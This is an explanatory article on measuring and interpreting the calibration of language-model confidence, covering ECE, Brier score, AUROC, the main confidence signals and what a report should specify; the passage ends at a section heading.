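# Calibration of language model confidence in deployed systems

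## What does it mean for confidence to be calibrated?

Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to a set of predictions matches the share of them that turn out right. A forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days is calibrated at that level if it rains on about eighty of them. The same idea applies to any system that attaches a probability to its output, such as a spam filter, a program that reads X-rays, or a large language model. Businesses now use language models to answer customers, sort documents and carry out tasks, often with nobody reading each output. If a model's confidence is calibrated, an operator can use the answers above a chosen confidence level and send the rest to a person. If it isn't, the operator can't treat the model's stated confidence as the probability that an answer is right.

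A few terms come first. A *predictor* is any system that gives an answer together with a number between 0 and 1. The number is its *confidence*, read as the probability that the answer is correct. The *correctness label* is the later verdict on the answer, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The standard measures of calibration need only a confidence and a correctness label for each case, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). The formal condition, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call perfect calibration, is

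$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Calibration is a condition on groups of cases. One wrong answer at confidence 0.8 does not show that a model is miscalibrated, just as one dry day does not show that an 80 per cent forecast of rain was wrong. The UK Met Office used to explain this to its readers and ask them to look at a long run of days instead, in a passage quoted in *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021). Calibration also depends on the population of questions over which the probability in the formula is taken, so a predictor can be calibrated on one population but not on another.

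### Where a language model's probabilities come from

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer made of the tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_T$, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the steps:

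$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1 \mid x) \times P(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_T \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{T-1}).$$

A three-token answer whose tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has probability 0.684, the product of the three. This is the probability that the model produces those exact words. It may differ from the probability that the answer is true, since a model can spread its probability over several phrasings of the same correct fact. A model can also write "I am 80% sure", and that figure may not match the token probabilities. The definitions that follow require only that each answer comes with a number between 0 and 1.

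Developers build language models in stages. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) describes large-scale training on next-token prediction, followed by adaptation through fine-tuning on examples or through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs over others. A *base model* has only been trained to predict text. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. The public almost always uses post-trained models, and post-training changes the token probabilities as well as the style of the replies.

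### One thousand answers

Suppose a company logs 1,000 answers from its model and someone checks which were right. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model used only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

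*Accuracy* is the share of right answers, here 810 out of 1,000, or 0.81. It does not depend on the model's stated confidence. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy, as shown in the last column. The model is poorly calibrated in the upper two rows, which contain most of the answers. *Discrimination* is the extent to which right answers carry higher confidence than wrong ones. The model has some discrimination, because accuracy falls from 90 to 70 to 60 per cent as confidence falls, but 60 of the 190 errors are in the group at 0.95.

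A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence, so a calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. The three points here are (0.95, 0.90), (0.80, 0.70) and (0.55, 0.60). The first two lie below the diagonal because confidence was too high, and the third lies above it because confidence was too low. The diagram does not show how many cases each point represents, so careful authors print a histogram of the confidences next to it.

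The simplest summary is *overconfidence*, mean confidence minus accuracy when that difference is positive. Mean confidence is 0.865, so overconfidence is 0.055. But gaps of opposite sign cancel in this figure: the hundred answers at 0.55, which did better than their confidence, hide part of the trouble elsewhere. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, avoids the cancelling by taking absolute values. It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin $B_m$:

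$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For the thousand answers, this comes to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.065, an average gap of 6.5 percentage points. The formula uses bins because real confidences take many values. Ten or fifteen bins of equal width are usual; *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) uses fifteen. The choice of bins affects the result. Putting all thousand answers into a single bin, for example, would lower the ECE to 0.055.

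How much six and a half points matter depends on the decision being made. Suppose using a wrong answer does four units of damage and withholding a right one does one unit. If confidence is calibrated, the best rule is to use answers with confidence above 4/(4+1) = 0.8, as Silva Filho and colleagues show for the general case. At exactly 0.80, the two options are equally good. Of 300 calibrated answers, 60 would be wrong and 240 right, so using them all and withholding them all would each do 240 units of damage. In the table, however, 90 of the 300 are wrong, so using them does 360 units of damage and withholding them does 210. An operator who takes the confidence at face value would consider the options equal, even though using the answers does 150 more units of damage.

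### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph that nobody needs in order to understand the number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win:

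$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-}),$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of a right answer and $c^{-}$ that of a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation. The example has 810 × 190 = 153,900 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 78,600 of them and ties in 53,700, which gives an AUROC of 0.685.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A model that gave 0.6 to every right answer and 0.4 to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 but an ECE of 0.4, because its accuracy would be 100% at 0.6 and 0% at 0.4. Milder versions of this occur in practice. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families and found that their confidence separated right from wrong answers well, but their ECE was high.

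Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it gives no meaning to any particular confidence value. This seems a little too harsh. An operator whose staff can check a hundred answers a day only needs the answers ranked by confidence to choose which ones to check. The confidence values themselves matter when the operator has to set a threshold, weigh costs, or tell a customer how far to trust an answer.

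### The Brier score

Both properties enter into the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the correctness label $y_i$:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. A right answer given with 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so confident errors raise the score the most. The sum over the thousand answers is 145.75, which gives a score of 0.146.

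The attraction of the Brier score is that it is a *strictly proper scoring rule*: the expected score is lowest when the predictor reports the true probability, and every other report makes it worse. *Calibration in Context* (2026) states the condition in general form; written out as a sum over the possible outcomes $y$, it is

$$\sum_{y} p(y)\,S(p,y) \;<\; \sum_{y} p(y)\,S(q,y) \quad \text{whenever } q \neq p,$$

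where $S$ is the score, $p$ the true distribution of the outcome and $q$ any other report. The 300 answers at 0.80 show it at work. Their true rate of success was 0.70, and reporting $q$ for each of them gives an average score of

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.21.$$

If a model's answers are correct 70% of the time, a reported confidence of 0.70 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The model's reported confidence of 0.80 scores 0.22, and a report of certainty would score 0.30. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The logarithmic loss that developers use to train neural networks is also strictly proper, but the expected calibration error (ECE) is not.

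That last equation also shows how to take the Brier score apart. With $n_k$ answers at confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$ in group $k$,

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}a_k(1-a_k)}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The first part is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.005 in the example. The remainder, which Silva Filho and colleagues call refinement loss, is 0.141. It would remain even if the confidences were perfectly calibrated, because each group would still mix right and wrong answers. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), following the meteorologist Murphy, splits this remainder into the uncertainty of the whole set minus a term for how much accuracy differs between groups. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.154 and the term subtracted is 0.013.

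So calibration accounts for about 3 per cent of this Brier score. A lower score can come from either better calibration or more correct answers, although *ConfidenceBench* (2026) presents lower values as a sign of better calibration.

Changing the confidences while leaving the answers alone makes the differences between the measures visible. Accuracy is 0.81 in every row.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
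|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, as logged | 0.065 | 0.146 | 0.685 |
| 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, matched to accuracy | 0 | 0.141 | 0.685 |
| 0.81 for every answer | 0 | 0.154 | 0.5 |

The middle row shows the aim of *recalibration*, fitting a function from raw confidence to observed accuracy on labelled cases. This removes the calibration part of the Brier score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The predictor in the bottom row always gives the overall accuracy as its confidence. It has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to check, and its Brier score is worse than that of the miscalibrated original. *CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC side by side for this reason.

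### The chosen answer and the other classes

All of the above scores only the answer that the predictor gave. A classifier usually gives more than that. A program that routes customer messages might assign 0.7 to "billing", 0.2 to "delivery" and 0.1 to "complaint", and one can ask whether all three numbers are right. Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish three standards:

- *Confidence calibration* looks only at the highest probability. Among messages whose top class has 0.7, that class should be correct 70 per cent of the time.
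- *Classwise calibration* takes each class in turn. Among messages with 0.2 for "delivery", a fifth should concern delivery, whether or not "delivery" was the top class.
- *Multiclass calibration* takes the whole list at once. Among messages with exactly (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the true classes should occur in those proportions.

With two classes, the standards are equivalent. With more, multiclass calibration implies the other two, and confidence calibration is much weaker than multiclass calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues complain that later authors have not always appreciated this difference. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) gives a predictor whose confidence-ECE is zero but whose average error, measured separately for each predicted class, is 0.4. The program would produce the same figures if it gave every message a confidence of 0.6, labelled equal numbers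 "billing" and "delivery", and was right on 20 per cent of the first group and all of the second. Its overall accuracy would be 60 per cent, matching its confidence, but that confidence would be 0.4 too high for "billing" and 0.4 too low for "delivery".

Each standard has its own ECE. The classwise version computes the binned gap for each class and averages over classes. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from tree-based classifiers, reports it as a check alongside the confidence version. In most papers, "ECE" without a qualifier refers to the confidence version. That version also suits a language model writing free text, because there is no fixed list of classes to average over.

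The Brier score has the same ambiguity, which changes its scale. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) sums the squared differences over all classes, so the score runs from 0 to 2. The version for a single confidence runs from 0 to 1. A uniform guess on four-option questions scores 0.75 in the medical question-answering study, which sums over the options, and 0.1875 in *ConfidenceBench*, which scores only the chosen option. Anyone comparing Brier scores from two papers should first check that they use the same formula.

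### From rain to neural networks

Weather forecasters were making such comparisons by 1920. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from that year in which Cleve Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts into ten bins and listed how often it rained for each bin. Rain followed eight of the fifteen forecasts between 40 and 49 per cent.

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters judged by an arbitrary score could learn to maximize it instead of forecasting what they believed. He meant his own score to give them no advantage in doing so. He also compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies in a series of 85 forecasts, and found that rain had followed no more than half of those that put its probability at 0.80 or above. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust the probability scale.

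Statisticians still quote the definition from Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, which calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the events given a probability of 30 per cent occur in the long run. Dawid noted that this is not sufficient for good forecasts, since someone who always quoted the long-term frequency of rain would be well calibrated. The paper also proves that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, whatever the record so far. Dawid saw this as a difficulty for the theory, because real forecasters are seldom well calibrated.

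The binned ECE is much more recent. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced it for two-class classifiers in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), using ten bins and comparing the predicted probability of the positive class with how often that class occurred. Researchers usually cite their 2015 conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, instead. Guo and colleagues then applied the measure to the confidence of the chosen class in modern neural networks. They found that a 110-layer image classifier's confidence far exceeded its accuracy, and they proposed a simple correction called temperature scaling. Their version of the ECE spread through deep learning after 2017, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense now give it for language models.

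## Which number counts as a language model's confidence?

There are several ways to measure a language model's confidence in an answer, and the resulting numbers often differ. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and the model answers "Paris". An auditor can look up the probability the model assigned to that word, ask the model how sure it is, or repeat the question ten times and count how often it answers "Paris". With access to the network, the auditor can also train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to the next token. These methods give the probabilities of different events, and only some give the probability that the answer is correct.

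| Signal | Event it gives the probability of | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an answer letter | The model picks this option from the list | Token probabilities | None |
| Probability of a whole answer | The model writes exactly these words | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | The model labels a proposed answer "True" | Token probabilities | A second reading of question and answer |
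| Stated confidence | The answer is right, going by the model's own text | Text only | A few more tokens |
| Stated digits weighted by token probabilities | The same, averaged over the digits the model might have written | Token probabilities | A few more tokens |
| Sampling agreement | The model gives an answer with this meaning when someone asks again | Text only | Several more answers |
| Probe | Whatever its training labels recorded, usually that the answer is right | Activations and labelled cases | Almost none once trained |

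Some, but not all, providers return token probabilities through their programming interfaces (APIs), as logarithms called *logprobs*. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can read the probabilities directly.

### Letters, strings and meanings

The simplest case is a multiple-choice question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, wrote out a question with lettered options, ended the prompt with "Answer:", and measured the probability the model gave each letter as the next token. A single token then represents each option, so probability isn't split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". This requires showing the model the options before it answers.

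In a multiple-choice question, the probability a model assigns to an answer letter is relative to the other options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. A probability of 0.9 for (B) therefore means that the model favours (B) over the other listed options, but it might not give (B) a 90 per cent chance of being correct if asked about that answer alone.

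Free text has no letters, and the obvious substitute is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, show what goes wrong. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. No string has a probability above 0.5, yet the model puts 0.9 on the French capital being Paris. The probability of a meaning is the sum over all the strings that express it:

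$$P(\text{meaning} \mid x) = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{meaning}} P(s \mid x).$$

If "It's Paris" were changed to "Rome" and the three probabilities stayed the same, the model's probability would be split between two cities, but "Paris" would still have a probability of 0.5. An operator who sends every answer below 0.8 to a person would send this one in both cases, although there is no good reason to do so in the first.

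Length causes a second problem. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of 0.36, while two such tokens have a product of 0.90, so long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the $T$ token probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{T} p_i\Bigr)^{1/T} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_i\Bigr).$$

This raises the three-token answer of the first section from 0.684 to 0.88. The score lies between 0 and 1, but it is no longer the probability of any event. Kuhn and colleagues say the practice has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification. They interpret it as assuming that a long sentence is, on average, no more uncertain than a short one.

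Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so a confidence score can be calculated from the whole output or from the final answer alone. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tests both options, using the arithmetic and the geometric mean of the token probabilities, on five open models and three sets of mathematical word problems. In all fifteen combinations of model and problem set, the better of the two whole-output scores had a lower ECE than either answer-only score. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares the same kinds of estimator and also finds that the full reasoning gives a more reliable signal.

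The answer-only scores do badly because the final number follows from the working, whether the working is right or wrong, so its tokens get a probability close to 1. For Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, the answer-only ECE on the three problem sets was 0.042, 0.190 and 0.028. These values equal its error rates, as they would if every answer had a confidence of 1. The whole-output scores also reflect small dips in token probability during the working. For Llama-3.1-8B, the running average of token probability tended to rise in outputs that ended correctly and fall in those that ended wrongly.

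The improvement has limits. The same Llama model's whole-output average had an ECE of 0.053 on a set where the model was 82 per cent accurate, but 0.457 on a harder set where it was 35 per cent accurate. A score that stayed near 0.8 on both sets would produce roughly these figures.

Monte Carlo dropout gave Ma and colleagues the lowest ECE on the hardest problem set for all five models. The method runs the same answer through the network about five times with random parts switched off, and measures how much the token probabilities vary. It requires a setting tuned for each model and problem set, and control over the network, which customers of a commercial API don't have.

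### Asking the model

Confidence can also be measured as the probability a model gives to a verdict on an answer, rather than to the answer itself. For *P(True)*, Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability of each letter. The proposed answer can be of any length or wording, since the model only has to produce one letter. But the model still has to judge the answer itself, and without examples in the prompt, most values lay near 0.5 and calibration was poor. Adding examples improved calibration, and on short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped.

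Two people can compute P(True) from the same output and get different numbers. Ma and colleagues divide the probability of "True" by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the probability of "True" as the API returns it. If a model gives 0.60 to "True", 0.20 to "False" and the rest to other tokens, the first rule yields 0.75 and the second 0.60. The amount of computation also depends on the method. The standard method has the model process the question and its own long answer again. Ma and colleagues instead appended the verification question to the original output, which cut the extra token processing by 88 per cent and left the ECE about the same.

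*Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when prompted, either with its answer or afterwards. A script extracts the number from the reply. Because this method needs only the model's text output, it works with every chat model. Its weakness is that the number is itself generated text, and models generate certain numbers disproportionately often.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify the sentences of SST-2, a standard test set, by sentiment and state its confidence each time. The model gave only eight different values across the entire set, and more than half of its responses were exactly 95 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses were also concentrated on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most frequent values made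 up between 78 and 92 per cent of responses across six models and three datasets. They also found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than the usual 0 to 100.

With eight values, an operator has few thresholds to choose from. On SST-2, withholding the least confident 23.6 per cent of answers left an accuracy of 97.9 per cent. An operator who needed 98 per cent had to use the next threshold and withhold 39.7 per cent of answers.

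The same sparsity can distort comparisons between methods. A common score, AUARC, is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers withheld. Many researchers join the points of that curve with straight lines, which treats a method as if it had thresholds between its actual confidence values. When Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods on four datasets, agreement among four samples ranked first with straight lines (0.808) but last with steps (0.683). Steps are correct here because an operator can't set a threshold that withholds only some of the answers with the same confidence value.

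Their remedy uses the digits that the model did not write. When it writes "95", it had probabilities for every possible first digit and every possible second digit, and the weighted version takes the average:

$$c = \frac{1}{100}\Bigl(\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)\Bigr).$$

Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The tens contribute 87 and the units 4, so the confidence is 0.91 instead of 0.95. The two digits are not independent, but the formula treats them as if they were, because an API returns the second digit's probabilities only for the first digit that the model wrote.

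On the four datasets, the weighting produced between 630 and 2,227 distinct values, compared with at most 12 before, and reaching 98 per cent accuracy on SST-2 now required withholding 28.1 per cent of answers. The ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The weighting therefore gives an operator finer thresholds and slightly better ranking, but does not improve calibration. There is also no single agreed formula. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a single digit from 0 to 9 and treats each digit as the midpoint of its interval, so its confidence can never exceed 0.95.

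A reply can also express doubt in words instead of a number. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a second model grade hedging words such as "probably" and "might" in the replies of 80 models. The resulting scores depend on the grader as well as the model being tested.

### Repeating the question, or looking inside

Sampling agreement estimates the probability of a meaning as the share of sampled answers that express it. Kuhn and colleagues draw several answers to the same question and treat two answers as having the same meaning if a small language model trained for that task classifies each as implying the other. They then compute the *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely the answers spread over different meanings. It is 0.33 for two ways of saying Paris plus London, and 0.94 for Paris, Rome and London.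 An entropy is not a probability, so nobody can check it for calibration without first converting it into one.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used ten answers per question. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True). But the method can fail to group answers with the same meaning. In one of their examples, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and so indicated uncertainty about a launch date on which the answers agreed.

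A more basic limit is that agreement measures how likely the model is to repeat an answer, even if the answer is wrong. A model that learned a common misconception will repeat it ten times out of ten, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with such errors. In a comparison on 50 very hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement correlated best with correctness, while stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to withhold. With so few questions, all the differences were within the margin of error.

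A probe is usually a linear classifier that learns to predict from the network's activations whether an answer is right. It needs access to the network and a set of labelled answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports an ECE of 0.044 for such a probe on a forecasting model, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70 per cent of the time.

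The probe may have learned which questions look hard, rather than what the model believes. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found that on most of their factual-recall tests, a classifier that saw only the words of the question, and no activations, did as well as the probe. Learning which questions look hard would also help explain why probes transfer poorly to new datasets. In the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe trained on other datasets was much less useful.

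### The text in front of the answer

Researchers have often compared stated confidence with token probabilities and have disagreed about which is better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, trace part of this disagreement to an easily overlooked choice of what text to put before the answer, which affects the probability of the answer's tokens.

They took five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, which makes 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each. Every model answered each question once, under a prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. This run fixed the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label. Kim and Kang then fed the same answer back to the model after different texts and read the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They used three contexts:

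- the bare question followed by "Answer:", both in the user's message;
- the same words, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply;
- the original prompt, with its request for a guess and a probability, and "Guess:" at the start of the reply.

Any change in the comparison between the two signals must then come from the context, because nothing else varies.

| Average over 20 settings | Bare question | Original prompt |
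|---|---|---|
| Mean token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| ECE of token score | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| AUROC of token score | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

The token score's average ECE is nearly the same in both columns, but only because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Within a single setting, the ECEs of stated confidence and token score differed by an average of 0.304 after the bare question, and changing the context shifted that gap by an average of 0.287. The change of context reversed which signal had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 settings. In all eight, the 95 per cent intervals excluded a tie in both contexts.

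The flips under ECE follow from the first row of the table. The token score was mostly too low after the bare question and too high in every setting after the original prompt. High scores are closer to the accuracy of a model that is usually right. The original prompt gave the token score the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above one half, and in none where it was below.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a change in their overall level can't explain a change in AUROC. The token score's AUROC was higher after the original prompt than after the bare question in all 20 settings. On average, the token score ranked the answers worse than stated confidence did after the bare question, but better after the original prompt. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same answers from the same models, depending on which prompt they used.

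Most of the shift came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess, and no complete sentence, which changed the ECE gap by 0.175. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the model's reply changed it by 0.031 on average. The short-guess instruction was also enough to put the token score slightly ahead on AUROC. Asking for a probability made almost no difference to the ranking.

One possible reason is that a chat model is likely to answer a bare question with a full sentence, such as "It's Paris", so the lone word "Paris" gets little probability even if all its likely replies name Paris. An instruction to be brief removes most of the competing phrasings, so the remaining probability depends more on which answer is right. This explanation is an inference, but two of Kim and Kang's results fit it. The instruction raised the mean token score from 0.185 to 0.562. In a multiple-choice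 format, where the answer is always a letter, changing the context had little effect on four of the five models. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, where the ECE gap still changed by as much as 0.343.

The shift also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters, and more weakly in base models. The experiments cover short English answers from open models that answered without reasoning first, so they don't show how large the effect is for a commercial reasoning model.

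A model's stated confidence also depends on how the answer and the prompt are worded. Kim and Kang put answers they had chosen after "Guess:" and let the model add the probability. On trivia questions, the standard form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than an equally correct listed alias. Across all the datasets, a correct answer got only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues found that slightly different prompt templates produced stated scores that barely correlated.

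Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral. They advise anyone who uses the score to screen a model's own answers to measure it under the prompt that produced those answers. This seems right for an audit, since that prompt is the context in use.

### One response or repeated tries

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *response calibration*, which concerns whether the one response the model gave is correct, from *capability calibration*, which concerns how often the model would get the question right over repeated tries. The two can differ even for a fixed prompt, because most deployed models choose their tokens partly at random.

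Take a question that a model gets right in 70 per cent of tries, and suppose that today's response is wrong. The best confidence for this response is 0. The best confidence for the model on this question is still 0.7. If $C$ is the correctness label of a random response, $\mu$ the expected accuracy on the question and $s$ the confidence, the equation that the first section worked out for answers right 70 per cent of the time becomes

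$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-C)^2\bigr] = (s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu).$$

The left side scores confidence against single responses, and the first term on the right scores it against expected accuracy. At a confidence of 0.7, that term is 0, and the remaining 0.21 comes entirely from the randomness of the responses.

Yang and colleagues prove that the best response-level confidence is always 0 or 1, but choosing the right one requires already knowing whether the response is correct. A realistic predictor lacks that information and can at best report how often responses like this one are correct.

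Expected accuracy is the natural target before the model has answered, for instance when an operator decides which model should get a question or how many tries to allow. If $\mu = 0.7$, the chance of at least one success in three independent tries is $1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$, whereas an estimate based on a single response's label would be 0 or 1. On a set of mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues predicted whether Qwen3-8B would succeed at least once in 64 tries. Predictions from one response's label had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for a probe trained on expected accuracy.

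A method's name doesn't always show what it estimates. Yang and colleagues use "P(True)" for the probability that the model says "Yes" when the prompt asks whether it can answer a question, with no answer shown. Kadavath and colleagues use "P(IK)", for "I know", to mean the chance that a model will answer a question correctly. To estimate it, they added an extra output to the model and retrained the whole network to predict the share of 30 sampled answers that were right. Measuring this chance, also called expected accuracy, takes many responses per question. Yang and colleagues drew 100, which still leaves a standard error of up to five percentage points. A company's log usually holds one response per question, so an auditor can use it to score responses but not to measure expected accuracy on each question.

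### What a report has to specify

Kim and Kang reviewed fifteen methods from twelve published studies that compare stated confidence with some probability. For four of the methods, the original researchers had not fully stated the context in which they obtained the probability, and for eight they had linked no code. Kim and Kang's checklist covers most of the items below. The items on sampling, probes and the target follow from the other studies.

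- **The answer:** the full prompt, including the template that marks the user's and the model's turns, and the settings for choosing tokens.
- **The string scored:** its exact text and its source. The confidence and the correctness label must refer to the same answer.
- **Token probabilities:** the complete text before the answer, the place where the answer begins, the tokens counted and the way of combining them.
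- **Stated confidence:** the wording of the request, the scale, the rule for extracting the number and the share of replies without a usable one. On a set of competition mathematics problems, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* could extract a number in only 3 of 50 cases.
- **Sampling agreement:** the number of samples, the randomness setting and the test for sameness of meaning.
- **Probe:** the layer it reads, and the questions and labels used to train it.
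- **Target:** the response given, or expected accuracy over repeated tries.
- **Correctness rule:** exact match or something looser. In Kim and Kang's data, this choice moved the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question and by 0.005 after the original prompt.
- **Measures:** the ECE with its bins, a ranking measure such as AUROC, and an interval for any difference between two signals.

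## What does a low calibration error prove?

Even if a report meets every item on that list and gives a low ECE, the confidences may be useless for choosing between answers, and another model with a higher ECE may be better to act on. These problems come mostly from the measure itself rather than from too little data. The argument therefore first assumes unlimited data, so that every measured accuracy equals the true rate, and considers finite samples later.

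### The same confidence for every answer

The constant predictor in the first section gave all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.81. Its ECE was zero, but its AUROC was 0.5 and its Brier score was 0.154, worse than the miscalibrated original's.

The operator in that section has a threshold of 0.8 and counts four units of damage for each wrong answer used and one for each right answer withheld. The constant predictor puts every answer above the threshold, so the operator uses them all, and the 190 wrong ones do 760 units of damage. With the original confidences, the operator uses the 600 answers at 0.95, withholds the 100 at 0.55 and can either use or withhold the 300 at 0.80. The total damage is 660 units if the operator uses those 300 and 510 if it withholds them. In both cases, the predictor with an ECE of 0.065 serves this operator better than the one with an ECE of zero.

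Anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can get an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero by replacing the model's confidence in each answer with that accuracy. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out that calibration can't distinguish this constant predictor from the best possible one, which gives the true probability for every input, although any reasonable loss function can.

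A score that barely varies can have a low calibration error for the same reason a constant score can. This may have happened with Llama-3.1-8B's whole-output score on the easier problem set in the previous section.

A low average error can also hide large errors on particular kinds of question. A constant confidence of 0.81 is 0.09 too low for the 600 answers with 90 per cent accuracy and 0.21 too high for the 100 with 60 per cent. Gopalan and Hu describe a medical predictor that is calibrated over all patients but not over a small group with a particular history. A stricter condition, *multicalibration*, requires calibration within each of a large collection of subgroups. A constant confidence meets this condition only if accuracy is the same in every subgroup.

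### A change in the third decimal place

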